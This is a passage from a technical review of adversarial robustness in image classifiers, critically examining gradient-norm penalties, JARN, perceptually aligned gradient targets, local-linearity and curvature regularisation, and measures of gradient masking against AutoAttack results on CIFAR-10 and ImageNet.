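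In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) trained a ReLU ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a penalty on the L1 norm of the loss gradient, then tested it with AutoAttack. At 4/255 it kept 6.8% accuracy, against 31.6% for an adversarially trained version. Its clean accuracy was only 16.9%, so the training itself had failed. The same recipe worked far better with smooth activation functions. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the failure to jumps in a ReLU network's gradient, because of which gradient descent is not guaranteed to reduce the penalty. Finlay and Oberman's ReLU network on CIFAR-10 did train properly, with a different form of the penalty, so we cannot tell from this result how much of its 41.3% would remain under AutoAttack.

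### Penalising gradients at adversarial points

If a penalty acts only at the training images, the obvious remedy is to apply it elsewhere too. Seck, Loosli and Canu (2019) did this in *L1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense*. They used an L1 penalty on the gradient of every output, ‖J‖₁,₁, instead of the loss gradient, to avoid the fading factor p − y. They do not specify whether the outputs are logits or probabilities.

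Seck and colleagues thought that penalising the gradient only at training images was insufficient, for two reasons. The penalty rarely made the derivatives very small, and small derivatives constrain the network only close to those images. Their experiments on MNIST support this. With the penalty applied only at clean training images and FGSM at 0.3, making a weak penalty 500 times stronger raised accuracy from 22.6% to 45.1% in the most responsive of three networks and from 3.2% to 6.4% in another. They concluded that this was not enough to call the networks robust.

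Their full method creates an FGSM example for each image, trains on both, and penalises the derivatives at both. Contrary to their argument, derivatives close to zero at two nearby points do not guarantee that the output hardly changes along the line between them. For example, 3t² − 2t³ has zero slope at t = 0 and t = 1 but rises from 0 to 1 between them. The paper's own inequality depends on the largest slope anywhere on the line.

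The experiments do not test the idea properly either. To save time, Seck and colleagues replaced the penalty with

Σₖ |Σᵢ ∂fᵢ/∂xₖ|

which adds up the derivatives of all the outputs f before taking the absolute value. If the outputs are probabilities, they always sum to 1 and this expression is always zero. If they are logits, the network can make it zero by subtracting the average logit from each one, which changes no prediction. Compared with adversarial training alone at 0.3, the three networks changed by +1.9, −0.9 and +1.1 points, and those differences say little about the value of flattening the function at adversarial points. FGSM was also both the training attack and the only test, a combination under which Gomes's network had learned to mask its gradients.

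In *Regularized Adversarial Training for Robust CNN Image Classification* (*Informatica*, 2025), Pham, Ho and Doan presented ATGR, a method whose training loss is the equally weighted sum of three terms: the loss on clean images, the loss on adversarial images, and the squared L2 norm of the loss gradient at the adversarial images. They tested it with six architectures on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 against FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and BIM, all of which are gradient-based attacks.

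In 15 of the 18 combinations, the network failed to learn. Accuracy was 13.4% on MNIST, 9.4% on CIFAR-10 and at most 0.9% on CIFAR-100, with or without an attack. These networks probably give every image the same label. A network usually misclassifies adversarial images, so p − y is large there and so is the penalty. A network that always assigns 10% to each of ten classes has a loss of 2.3 on clean images, 2.3 on attacked ones and no gradient, for a total of 4.6. The penalty for a gradient with an L2 norm of 2.2 is larger than that total, so ignoring the image can give the lowest total loss.

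Pham and colleagues measure robustness by the drop in accuracy under attack, which is zero for a network whose accuracy is already at chance without an attack. They describe these networks as conservative and suggest using them to detect attacks, but they did not test this, and a network with a constant output could not detect attacks.

DenseNet121 was the only architecture that learned. On CIFAR-10 it scored 75.0% on clean images, 18.1% under FGSM, 25.3% under Carlini-Wagner and 8.8% under BIM, but 75.0% again under PGD. BIM is PGD without the random start, so the PGD run must have failed. One possible cause is that the attack took only a single step of about 2/255, as in the paper's formula for generating PGD training examples, while FGSM and BIM had a perturbation limit of 0.1, or 25.5/255. Of the four attacks, BIM gives the lowest upper limit on this network's robust accuracy, slightly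 below the 10% that guessing would achieve.

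## Training gradients to look like the image

A norm penalty shrinks a gradient but does not constrain its direction. When displayed as an image, the loss gradient of an ordinary classifier looks like noise, while that of an adversarially trained classifier shows the outlines of the object in the photograph. Researchers call the second kind perceptually aligned. The difference also appears when they change an image's pixels to raise the score of a chosen class. Using an ordinary network makes the image grainy, while using an adversarially trained one makes it resemble the chosen class. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019), Kaur, Cohen and Lipton found the same effect under randomised smoothing, so adversarial training is not the only cause.

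Several groups then tried the reverse. They trained networks to have image-like gradients and tested whether robustness followed.

### Why direction could matter

A network can satisfy a norm penalty just by scaling down all its logits. This doesn't change the direction of any gradient, so it can't help the network meet a target for gradient direction.

In one simple case, direction alone determines the distance to the boundary. In a ReLU network without bias terms, doubling the pixel values doubles every logit, so the logit margin m equals g · x, where g is the margin's gradient. To first order, the L2 distance to the boundary is then

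m / ‖g‖₂ = (g · x) / ‖g‖₂ = ‖x‖₂ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the gradient and the image. The length of the gradient cancels. For a CIFAR-10 image with an L2 length of 28, a cosine of 0.012 puts the boundary 0.34 away, and a cosine of 0.05 puts it 1.4 away. Even a faint resemblance to the image could therefore go with a large gain.

Bias terms break this link. Suppose g · x is 10 and ‖g‖₂ is 5. Without a bias, the boundary is 2 away. A bias of −9.5 reduces the margin to 0.5 and the distance to 0.1, but the gradient and any picture of it stay the same. *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (Chan, Tay and colleagues, 2019) quotes a more general theorem by Etmann and colleagues, in which the first-order distance is at most |g · x|/‖g‖₂ plus a constant divided by ‖g‖₂. Because this is an upper limit, better alignment allows more robustness but does not guarantee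 any.

### JARN

The method of Chan and colleagues, JARN, borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real ones. What they call the Jacobian is the loss gradient. It has one value for each pixel value, so it has the shape of an image. A training step works as follows:

1. The trainer adds uniform random noise to the image and computes the classifier's cross-entropy loss L.
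2. Backpropagation gives the loss gradient ∇ₓL.
3. A small adaptor network A converts the gradient into the range of an image. It recombines the colour values at each pixel and passes the result through a tanh function.
4. The discriminator D estimates the probability that its input is a real training image, once for the image and once for the adapted gradient.
5. The trainer updates the classifier and the adaptor to fool the discriminator, and periodically updates the discriminator to resist them.

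The adversarial loss is

L_adv = log D(x) + log(1 − D(A(∇ₓL)))

The classifier minimises L + λL_adv, the adaptor minimises L_adv, and the discriminator maximises it. Without the adaptor, the discriminator could recognise gradients by their unusual pixel values, and the classifier would learn little from it. The adaptor can also multiply the gradient by a constant, so JARN does not directly push the gradient to be small.

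Chan and colleagues prove that the adversarial loss is lowest when the adapted gradient equals the input image. But the loss would be equally low if each gradient reproduced some other training image, because the discriminator does not compare each gradient with its own image.

They trained WideResNets on CIFAR-10 and used JARN only for the last quarter of training. An epoch took 217 seconds, compared with 704 for adversarial training with seven PGD steps. The table gives percentage accuracy at an L-infinity perturbation limit of 8/255.

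| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 5 steps | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95.0 | 13.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random noise only | 94.0 | 67.4 | 44.6 | 19.7 | 7.5 |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 95.7 | 28.3 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| JARN | 93.9 | 67.2 | 50.0 | 27.6 | 15.5 |
| PGD training | 87.3 | 56.2 | 55.5 | 47.3 | 45.9 |
| JARN with FGSM training | 84.8 | 65.7 | 60.1 | 51.8 | 46.7 |

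The random noise that JARN adds to its training images accounts for about half of the 15.5%. Accuracy was still falling steeply at 20 steps. Chan and colleagues conclude that image-like gradients protect better than small ones, but their norm penalty was probably very weak, since it left clean accuracy above that of the undefended network. Finlay and Oberman's penalised networks did far better at the same limit, though under different attacks.

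### JARN under AutoAttack

Croce and Hein retrained a JARN network with the published code and attacked it with AutoAttack at the same L-infinity limit of 8/255. The network's clean accuracy was 93.79%. Under attack, it correctly classified only 26 of the 10,000 test images, a robust accuracy of 0.26% compared with the reported 15.5%.

The gap shows that the original attack greatly overstated JARN's robustness, but not why. Either masked gradients or an attack that stopped too early on usable gradients would produce such a gap. The results of the separate attacks help to distinguish these explanations, particularly when compared with the results for a ResNet-110 that Pang and colleagues trained with a replacement for the standard softmax cross-entropy loss.

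| Robust accuracy at 8/255, in per cent | JARN | Pang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reported in the original paper | 15.5 | 31.4 |
| Self-adjusting PGD, cross-entropy | 2.06 | 89.48 |
| Self-adjusting PGD, logit ratio | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| FAB | 58.13 | 0.00 |
| Square Attack | 71.43 | 35.82 |
| All four combined | 0.26 | 0.00 |

The ResNet-110's results are a clear case of masking. Attacks that followed the cross-entropy gradient barely worked, while an attack using a different loss fooled the network on every image. On JARN, the cross-entropy attack found nearly all the adversarial examples once it had 100 steps and a better step size. In the original results, each doubling of the number of steps had multiplied accuracy by about 0.56. Continuing that trend to 100 steps would give roughly 4%, close to the 2.06% that Croce and Hein measured. Most of the gap therefore seems to result from the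 original attack being short. FAB's poor result suggests some local distortion, because FAB treats the nearby decision boundary as flat and should do well where the network is nearly linear.

Chan and colleagues argued that JARN did not rely on gradient masking because transferred examples were less effective than white-box attacks. JARN's accuracy was 76.7% on PGD examples built on a PGD-trained network, 17.4% on examples built on another JARN network with a different random initialisation, and 15.5% under white-box PGD. This is the order expected without masking, but the comparison could not show that 15.5% was itself far too high.

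Because Croce and Hein retrained the network, the two robust accuracies come from different training runs. They tested JARN only on its own, not combined with FGSM training. The combined version did well under 20-step PGD, but it beat ordinary PGD training by only 0.8 points. The MNIST result, 98.1% under 40-step PGD at a limit of 0.3, is also suspect. It is higher than the accuracy originally claimed for any of the nine MNIST models that Croce and Hein tested at that limit, and all nine scored below their original claims under AutoAttack.

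### Adding a size penalty

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Jacobian Norm with Selective Input Gradient Regularization*, combined JARN's idea with penalties on gradient size. Their method, J-SIGR, adds two terms to the cross-entropy:

λ_m Σ_d (s_d · ∂L/∂x_d)² + λ_j‖J(x)‖_F²

The second term is the usual Jacobian penalty. They describe J as the Jacobian of the logits, although their notation defines the network's outputs as probabilities. The first term uses s_d to switch the penalty on or off for each pixel value. To set s_d, they compute the network's gradient at a slightly noisy copy of the image and pass it through a JARN-style adaptor, which produces a map of the important features. The penalty applies (s_d is 1) where the map is at or below a threshold and is off (s_d is 0) elsewhere, so the loss gradient can stay large in the important parts of the image.

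Even if the gain from J-SIGR is real, it could come from smaller gradients, since the method always penalises their size. Liu and colleagues report no CIFAR-10 comparison that changes only the choice of pixels. Adversarial training may also have contributed, since it is mentioned in the caption of one results table, though it does not appear in the training algorithm.

The main claim for J-SIGR concerns transferred attacks. On CIFAR-10, a J-SIGR network kept 78.1% accuracy on examples built against a PGD-trained network. In black-box tests on 200 images, ZOO succeeded on 49.0% against J-SIGR and about 80% against an adversarially trained network, while a substitute-model attack succeeded on 48.8% and about 77%. These results are weak evidence of white-box robustness, since JARN kept 76.7% accuracy on examples from a PGD-trained network but almost no accuracy under AutoAttack.

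The white-box results are inconsistent. In one table, a ResNet-20 with 90.1% clean accuracy has 57.6% accuracy under seven-step PGD at 8/255. In another, the same architecture with the same clean accuracy has 53.7% under PGD and 57.6% under FGSM, so the first table probably lists the FGSM result by mistake. Even 53.7% would be surprisingly high for such a small network. The best ResNet-18 among the CIFAR-10 models Croce and Hein tested at 8/255 had 43.2% accuracy under AutoAttack.

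Liu and colleagues also report that accuracy stops falling beyond 40 attack steps or a perturbation limit of 0.5, and they take this as evidence that stronger attacks do not break the defence. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.5 lets an attacker turn the whole image mid-grey, so accuracy above chance at that limit means the attack failed. They did not run AutoAttack.

### Matching directions without penalising size

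Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, separated direction from size more cleanly. For every class t, they compare the gradient of that class's logit with a target direction gₜ:

L + λ Σₜ (1 − cos(∇ₓzₜ, gₜ))

The cosine depends only on direction, so the gradient's length does not affect the added term. The targets come from sources that involve no robust network, since such a network might pass its own robustness to the one being trained. Three of the sources set gₜ = rₜ − x, which points from the image x to a representative rₜ of the class. The representative is one arbitrary training image from the class, the class mean, or the class's training image nearest to x.

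The fourth source is a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. Such a model can estimate the direction in which an image becomes more probable, either among all images or among those of one class. Subtracting the general direction from the class-specific one gives the direction that makes the class itself more probable:

∇ₓ log p(t | x) = ∇ₓ log p(x | t) − ∇ₓ log p(x)

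An experiment in two dimensions suggests how training the gradient's direction can improve robustness. Ganz and colleagues placed all their data on a straight line in the plane. An ordinary network separated the two classes perfectly, but its decision boundary ran so close to the line that a small step off the line could cross it, and PGD reduced its accuracy to zero. A network trained with nearest-neighbour targets, whose directions lie along the line, kept 75.5% accuracy under the same attack. Training with these targets had discouraged sensitivity to changes that never occur in the data.

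The main experiments used AutoAttack. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

| Training | ResNet-18 clean | L2, 0.5 | L-infinity, 8/255 | ViT clean | L2, 0.5 | L-infinity, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 80.5 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| One image per class | 79.5 | 46.6 | 13.5 | 78.1 | 15.5 | 0.21 |
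| Class mean | 81.4 | 47.3 | 11.2 | 79.0 | 13.7 | 0.17 |
| Nearest neighbour | 80.7 | 42.1 | 7.5 | 79.0 | 13.9 | 0.15 |
| Diffusion model | 78.6 | 55.4 | 24.0 | 85.8 | 61.0 | 22.1 |
| Adversarial training, L-infinity | 82.5 | 56.6 | 37.6 | 62.2 | 42.8 | 24.6 |
| Adversarial training, L2 | 86.8 | 60.8 | 19.6 | 72.8 | 43.0 | 8.1 |

The network reached an L2 robust accuracy of 55.4% under AutoAttack without ever seeing a perturbed training image. This is much stronger evidence than JARN or J-SIGR offers, and it means that the decision boundaries moved. The ratio of margin to slope must have grown, although the objective did not penalise large slopes.

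Comparisons with adversarial training are less reliable. The L-infinity-trained ResNet-18 had 37.6% robust accuracy, about six points less than the best ResNet-18 in Croce and Hein's tests at 8/255. Ganz and colleagues also added their cosine term to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, and raised robust accuracy at 8/255 from 43.5% to 45.8%. Croce and Hein measured 53.1% for the published TRADES network with the same architecture at nearly the same limit.

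The gain in robustness may come as much from the classifier's smoothness as from the gradients' appearance. Strengthening the cosine term made the gradients look more meaningful and the networks more robust, and the diffusion targets gave the best results. But smoothness could explain why the simpler targets work. If a classifier scored each class by −½‖x − rₜ‖², with rₜ fixed, its gradients would be exactly rₜ − x, and its margins would be linear in the pixels. Training towards one arbitrary image per class therefore copies the gradient directions of a very smooth classifier. Those targets look like two photographs laid over each other, yet on the ResNet-18 they worked better than nearest-neighbour targets, which jump whenever the nearest image changes.

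### Image edges as the target

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tried a simpler target on full-size ImageNet photographs. They first measured how closely the gradients of Swin transformers, a type of vision transformer, follow the edges in an image. To do this, they compared an edge map, which shows how sharply brightness changes at each pixel, with a saliency map, which shows the largest absolute derivative of a class logit at each pixel. The logarithms of the two maps had a correlation of −0.45 in the undefended network, which means it tended to be more sensitive in flat regions, and +0.56 in an adversarially trained one.

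To impose the pattern, they added a cosine loss between the gradient of a class logit and the edge map:

1 − cos(∇ₓzₜ, |gᵤ ∗ x|² + |gᵥ ∗ x|²)

Here gᵤ and gᵥ are filters that detect horizontal and vertical changes, and ∗ means convolution. The class t was drawn at random, favouring classes to which the network gave a higher probability. The loss did not penalise the size of the gradient. The table gives accuracy in per cent and correlations with the edge map. AutoAttack used an L-infinity limit of 4/255.

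| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Saliency correlation | Loss-gradient correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.19 | 0.00 | −0.45 | −0.44 |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 77.78 | 51.58 | +0.56 | +0.57 |
| Adversarial training | 77.20 | 56.16 | +0.56 | +0.57 |
| Edge regularisation | 76.80 | 35.02 | +0.61 | +0.39 |

The gain from 0% to 35.02% on ImageNet is substantial, about 60% of what adversarial training achieved. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues take it as evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness. But the edge-regularised network, whose saliency maps matched the edges most closely, was the least robust of the three defended networks.

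This may be partly because the edge map is the same for every class, so a network could align its class gradients with the edges by adding one edge-sensitive function to all its logits. Doing so would change neither the predictions nor the robustness, and the function would cancel in the loss gradient Jᵀ(p − y), because the entries of p − y sum to zero. The edge-regularised network's loss gradient followed the edges less closely than its saliency map did, as it would if the network partly used this shortcut. The shortcut cannot explain the whole effect, since the network became considerably more robust.

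### Image-like gradients without robustness

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also tried aligning the saliency map itself with the edges. Training matched the two, but the network did not become robust. A saliency map discards the signs of the derivatives, and the network had learned gradients whose size followed the edges but whose signs flipped from pixel to pixel. Gradients are commonly displayed as absolute values, which would have hidden this problem.

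Ganz and colleagues found that, in vision transformers, the three simple kinds of target made the gradients visibly more aligned than those of the undefended network, but robust accuracy at 8/255 was at most 0.21%. Robust accuracy against L2 attacks was around 14% to 15%, so how robust the networks look also depends on the attack. They assessed alignment by eye and note that no accepted measure of it exists.

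A gradient that looks like the image is therefore an unreliable sign of robustness, even though training for the right directions can produce some robustness. Noise-like gradients are more informative. The undefended networks in these studies had them and failed almost completely under L-infinity attack. This fits Etmann and colleagues' theorem, in which poor alignment between the image and the gradient limits the distance to the decision boundary, while good alignment allows a larger distance without guaranteeing it. An evaluator who sees an object's outline in the gradient still has to attack the network to learn whether it is robust.

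## How the gradient changes around an input

Most gradient penalties act only at the training images, but the gradient can change as an attack moves the input away from them. Suppose the input x is a single number, the loss is 50x², and an attacker may change x by up to 0.2. The gradient at x = 0 is zero, so a gradient-norm penalty has nothing to reduce there. But the loss at x = 0.2 is 2, so the probability of the true class has fallen from 1 to 0.14.

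Neither FGSM nor PGD can move from exactly 0, but a random start lets them escape. At x = 0.01 the gradient is 1, and PGD with steps of 0.05 moves to 0.06, 0.11, 0.16 and finally 0.2, the edge of the permitted range.

### Local-linearity error

The gradient at x predicts that a change δ will raise the loss by ∇ₓL(x) · δ. The local-linearity error is the largest gap, within the perturbation limit, between the true loss and this straight-line prediction:

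γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of |L(x + δ) − L(x) − ∇ₓL(x) · δ|

The true change in the loss is the predicted change plus a remainder, and the remainder cannot be larger than γ. Therefore

|L(x + δ) − L(x)| ≤ |∇ₓL(x) · δ| + γ(ε, x) ≤ ε‖∇ₓL(x)‖_q + γ(ε, x)

where q again denotes the dual norm. If the gradient term and the local-linearity error are both small, no permitted change can raise the loss much. A gradient-norm penalty controls only the gradient term. For the loss 50x² and a limit of 0.2, γ is 2 at every x. At x = 0 the gradient term is zero and the bound is 2. At x = 0.1 the gradient is 10, the gradient term is 2 and the bound is 4, which is exactly how much the loss rises between 0.1 and 0.3.

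Curvature determines how fast γ grows. If the gradient changes by at most K per unit of L2 distance, the error in the predicted slope grows from zero to at most Kε at the edge of the region, and integrating that error over the distance gives γ ≤ Kε²/2. Raising the limit from 2/255 to 8/255 therefore multiplies the gradient term by 4 but can multiply the curvature term by 16. This fits the results of Finlay and Oberman, whose penalised networks came close to adversarial training at 2/255 and fell well behind at 8/255.

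### Local linearity regularisation

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, penalise both terms of the bound. For each image, their method takes a few gradient steps to find the change δ* at which the straight-line prediction is worst. It then minimises

L(x) + λγ(ε, x) + μ|∇ₓL(x) · δ*|

with the gap at δ* as the estimate of γ. The search resembles the inner loop of adversarial training, but it looks for the largest prediction error instead of the largest loss. It also needs fewer steps, and Qin and colleagues trained ImageNet networks about five times faster than with adversarial training. The best of them kept 47% accuracy at 4/255 under a strong white-box attack.

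The penalty on γ should discourage the kind of masking that Gomes found in FGSM-trained networks, where the loss rises steeply close to the image and then drops. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a network trained with the penalty kept 54.2% accuracy under a 20-step attack on the cross-entropy. A much stronger attack, which tried each wrong class in turn and used differences of logits, lowered this to 51.1%. An adversarially trained network fell further, from 56.8% to 48.8%, so it would have looked like the more robust of the two if only the weaker attack had been used.

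Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on a published CIFAR-10 network from the same work and measured 52.84% robust accuracy, close to the 52.81% Qin and colleagues had reported. Few other defences in their tests held up as well. The method still estimates γ with a search, which could miss a large gap if the gradients it follows are useless.

### Penalising curvature

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness via Curvature Regularization, and Vice Versa*, observed that adversarial training makes the loss much less curved around the training images. They then penalised curvature directly, without adversarial training. Their method, CURE, continues the training of an ordinary network with the added term

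‖∇ₓL(x + hz) − ∇ₓL(x)‖²

Here z is a unit vector along the sign of the loss gradient, and h is the step length. If the gradient is the same at both ends of the step, the term is zero. For the loss 50x², a step of 0.1 changes the gradient by 10 from any starting point.

Gomes tested CURE alongside networks trained with a Frobenius-norm Jacobian penalty, and two of the networks happened to have the same accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. The figures are percentages on a small test sample, and the attacks used a perturbation size of 8/255.

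| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian penalty, λ = 0.1 | 77.5 | 12.0 | 4.5 | 18.0 | 4.0 |
| Jacobian penalty, λ = 0.5 | 71.0 | 15.0 | 9.0 | 19.0 | 6.0 |
| Jacobian penalty, λ = 1 | 63.5 | 18.5 | 13.0 | 22.0 | 10.0 |
| CURE | 77.5 | 40.5 | 35.5 | 48.0 | 33.5 |

At 77.5% clean accuracy, the CURE network had 33.5% accuracy under AutoAttack and the Jacobian-penalised network had 4.0%. The networks may differ in architecture, and each is a single training run, but a gap of nearly 30 points is hard to attribute to either. PGD and AutoAttack give nearly the same accuracy on all four networks, so none of them shows the gradient masking that would make PGD misleading. Croce and Hein found a similarly small difference for a published CURE network, with 38.5% under AutoAttack against an originally reported 41.4%. The Jacobian-penalised networks therefore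 have usable gradients but little robustness at this perturbation limit.

SOAR, short for second-order adversarial regularisation, starts from a second-order approximation of the loss:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ∇ₓL(x) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. SOAR minimises an upper bound on the largest value this approximation can take within the perturbation limit. The approximation is exact for 50x², but it can be very inaccurate for a confident classifier, because confidence shrinks the second derivatives of the cross-entropy as well as the first.

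In the earlier two-class example with a margin of 10 logits, the gradient predicts a rise in the loss of 0.0014, but the true rise is about 21. Adding the second-order term raises the prediction only to 0.024. The local-linearity error is also about 21, because it is the difference between the gradient's prediction and the actual loss at the end of the step. To reduce the underestimate, SOAR computes its penalty at a slightly perturbed copy of each image.

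Even with that precaution, SOAR's good results under cross-entropy PGD did not hold up under AutoAttack, but the published networks trained with local linearity regularisation or CURE lost at most about three points.

### The curvature of activation functions

Curvature can also come from the activation function, which each unit applies to its input. ReLU is straight except for a sharp corner at zero. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, replaced it with smooth functions whose sharpest bend they could set. The simplest is a softplus,

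σ(z) = (1/α) ln(1 + e^(αz))

whose second derivative peaks at zero with a value of α/4. They also used a version of the Swish function, with a peak of α/2, and a third function with a peak of α. They combined these functions with three methods of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and tested every network with AutoAttack at 8/255.

Robust accuracy was highest when the peak second derivative was between 4 and 10, and it fell on either side. For peaks below about 15, the three functions gave nearly the same robust accuracy at the same peak. With a peak of 7, a ResNet-18 reached 54.8% robust accuracy, compared with 51.4% for ReLU and 51.7% for GELU, a common smooth alternative. Yu and colleagues trained each setting only once, so small differences between neighbouring settings could be due to chance, but the overall rise and fall appeared with two architectures and in a further test on CIFAR-100.

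The peak value alone cannot explain the differences in robust accuracy. Among the standard smooth functions, ELU has the largest peak, 1.0, but the lowest robust accuracy, 43.1%. Under the proposed rule, it should have done better than Swish, which has a peak of 0.5 and reached 48.1%.

Changing α does not change which functions the network can represent, because all three of Yu and colleagues' activation functions satisfy σ_α(z) = σ₁(αz)/α. A network with α = 1 can therefore copy a network with α = 28 exactly, by multiplying the weights and biases into each unit by 28 and dividing the weights out of it by 28. This contradicts Yu and colleagues' argument that too little curvature limits what the network can express. The effect of α must instead come from training, for example through the initial size of the weights.

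The proposed mechanism also concerns how the loss curves as the weights change. Yu and colleagues measured second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights in networks without adversarial training, and found them smallest when the activation function's peak curvature was between 4 and 10. They did not measure how the loss curves as the pixels change. Their results support choosing a moderately bent activation function for adversarial training but don't establish that it makes the loss straighter around an image.

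### Alignment and variance as measurements

The same quantities can serve as diagnostics on a finished network. Gradient alignment is the cosine of the angle between loss gradients at nearby points:

cos(∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η))

where η is a random change within the perturbation limit, and the evaluator averages over images. A value of 1 means that the gradient keeps its direction, and a value near 0 means that the two directions are unrelated. The measure is best known from training on single-step attacks, where alignment can suddenly collapse.

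Input-gradient variance measures how much the gradient varies, in both length and direction, when small random noise is added to the image. A directional version first scales the gradient at each noisy image to length 1. If the average of these unit vectors has length r, the directional variance is 1 − r and the average cosine between the gradients at two independent noisy images is r². A directional variance of 0.5 therefore corresponds to an average cosine of 0.25.

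Neither low alignment nor high variance proves that an attack will fail. For the loss 50x², the gradients at 0.01 and −0.01 are 1 and −1, so their cosine is −1. At 1.01 and 0.99 the gradients are 101 and 99, so their cosine is 1. The curvature is the same in both places, and PGD with a random start works in both. Alignment depends on the size of the gradient's change relative to the gradient itself, so it tends to be low where the gradient is small, as it often is at a training image.

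### Measuring masking on CIFAR-10 networks

Gomes proposed several numerical measures to replace the checklist of warning signs. Besides the average gradient norm, they include:

- the cosine between the changes that FGSM and ten-step PGD make to an image
- PGD collinearity, the average cosine between the changes from consecutive PGD iterations
- linearisation error, the relative error of a straight-line prediction of the predicted class's logit
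- the cosine between the gradient of a logit difference at the image and its gradient at the nearby error that DeepFool finds.

The table gives some of his test results at 8/255. Adversarial Interpolation, like Feature Scatter, is a published variant of adversarial training.

| Network | PGD, % | AutoAttack, % | Gradient norm | Linearisation error | FGSM–PGD cosine | DeepFool cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
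| Undefended ResNet-18 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.068 | 3.85 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| Jacobian penalty, λ = 1 | 13.0 | 10.0 | 0.025 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| CURE | 35.5 | 33.5 | 0.012 | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| PGD training at 8/255 | 29.5 | 27.5 | 0.020 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| FGSM training at 16/255 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.742 | 11.28 | 0.07 | 0.79 |
| Clipped parameter gradients | 11.5 | 0.0 | 0.101 | 4.63 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
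| Feature Scatter | 67.5 | 39.0 | 0.021 | 2.01 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 73.5 | 39.0 | 0.022 | 2.97 | 0.45 | 0.16 |

The gradient norm doesn't identify the cases where a PGD attack most overestimates robustness. Networks trained with Feature Scatter and with PGD have almost the same norm, but relative to AutoAttack, the PGD attack overestimates robustness by 28.5 points for the Feature Scatter network and 2 points for the PGD-trained one. Linearisation error does distinguish the two networks, but it is flawed because it divides by the logit. Adding 100 to every logit would usually make the relative error much smaller without changing any predictions or the absolute error.

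Gomes validated the measures against the accuracy gap between FGSM and PGD and the gap between FGSM and AutoAttack. He concluded that the FGSM–PGD cosine and PGD collinearity worked best. The validation is partly circular, because a network on which FGSM and PGD move in different directions is likely to show different accuracies under the two attacks. He also used FGSM, a weak one-step attack, as the reference point, although PGD is more likely to mislead an evaluator.

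Both favoured measures distinguish smooth networks from irregular ones, but not masked networks from undefended ones. The undefended ResNet-18 has an FGSM–PGD cosine of 0.06, lower than that of the network with clipped parameter gradients. PGD still fools the undefended network on every image because PGD recomputes the gradient after each step. The cosine is more useful together with a PGD result. A network that keeps high accuracy under PGD despite a low cosine should be tested with a stronger attack. On CIFAR-10, this rule would have picked out Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation. The published defences that remained robust under AutoAttack had cosines of 0.65 or more.

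Gomes ranked the DeepFool cosine last, but it looks better when compared with the most important gap, the drop in accuracy from PGD to AutoAttack. The three networks with the largest drops have the three lowest cosines, and every undefended network scores higher. However, this pattern rests on only three networks, nobody predicted it, and an undefended ResNet-18 scored only 0.21 on training images. It is worth testing on more networks.

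Gomes notes that the thresholds depend on the architecture and that each architecture needs a known robust network for comparison. All the thresholds would therefore need recalibrating for a different architecture.

### Unstable gradients in classifiers trained by reward

Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, used similar measures to explain an apparent gain in robustness. They trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning. Half of the time they sampled a class from the network's own probabilities, and otherwise they chose one uniformly at random. They rewarded a correct choice by making the network more likely to pick that class.

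This is closer to ordinary training than the name suggests. Only correct picks change the weights, and they apply the usual cross-entropy update. On average, an image gets that update multiplied by the chance of picking its true class. With ten classes that chance is 0.5p + 0.05, where p is the network's probability for the true class, so the method gives less weight to images that the network gets wrong. The reward-trained networks trained for 2,000 epochs and the supervised ones for 100, which could explain some of the difference between them.

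The table gives accuracy in per cent for a six-layer network on CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Attack | Supervised | Reward-trained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7 | 88.5 |
| PGD, L2, 2.0 | 17.6 | 69.1 |
| PGD, L2, 7.0 | 5.0 | 55.8 |
| PGD, L-infinity, 8/255 | 13.4 | 15.8 |
| L2 PGD examples built on the supervised network | 5.8 | 8.3 |
| AutoAttack | 11.6 | 12.0 |

For each network, AutoAttack's figures never rise from one component to the next, as one would expect if each component attacked only the images that had survived the earlier components. The table gives the last figure.

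The L2 results must greatly overstate robustness. A change of 8/255 in each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 pixel values has an L2 length of 1.74, so every image allowed in the L-infinity attack also lies within the L2 limit of 2.0. The reward-trained network's true robust accuracy at that L2 limit therefore cannot exceed 15.8%, but its accuracy under L2 PGD was 69.1%. L2 PGD failed to find adversarial examples that exist for more than half of the test images. Zou and colleagues recognise that the training mainly makes adversarial examples harder to find and does not remove them, but they still describe this as a useful defence.

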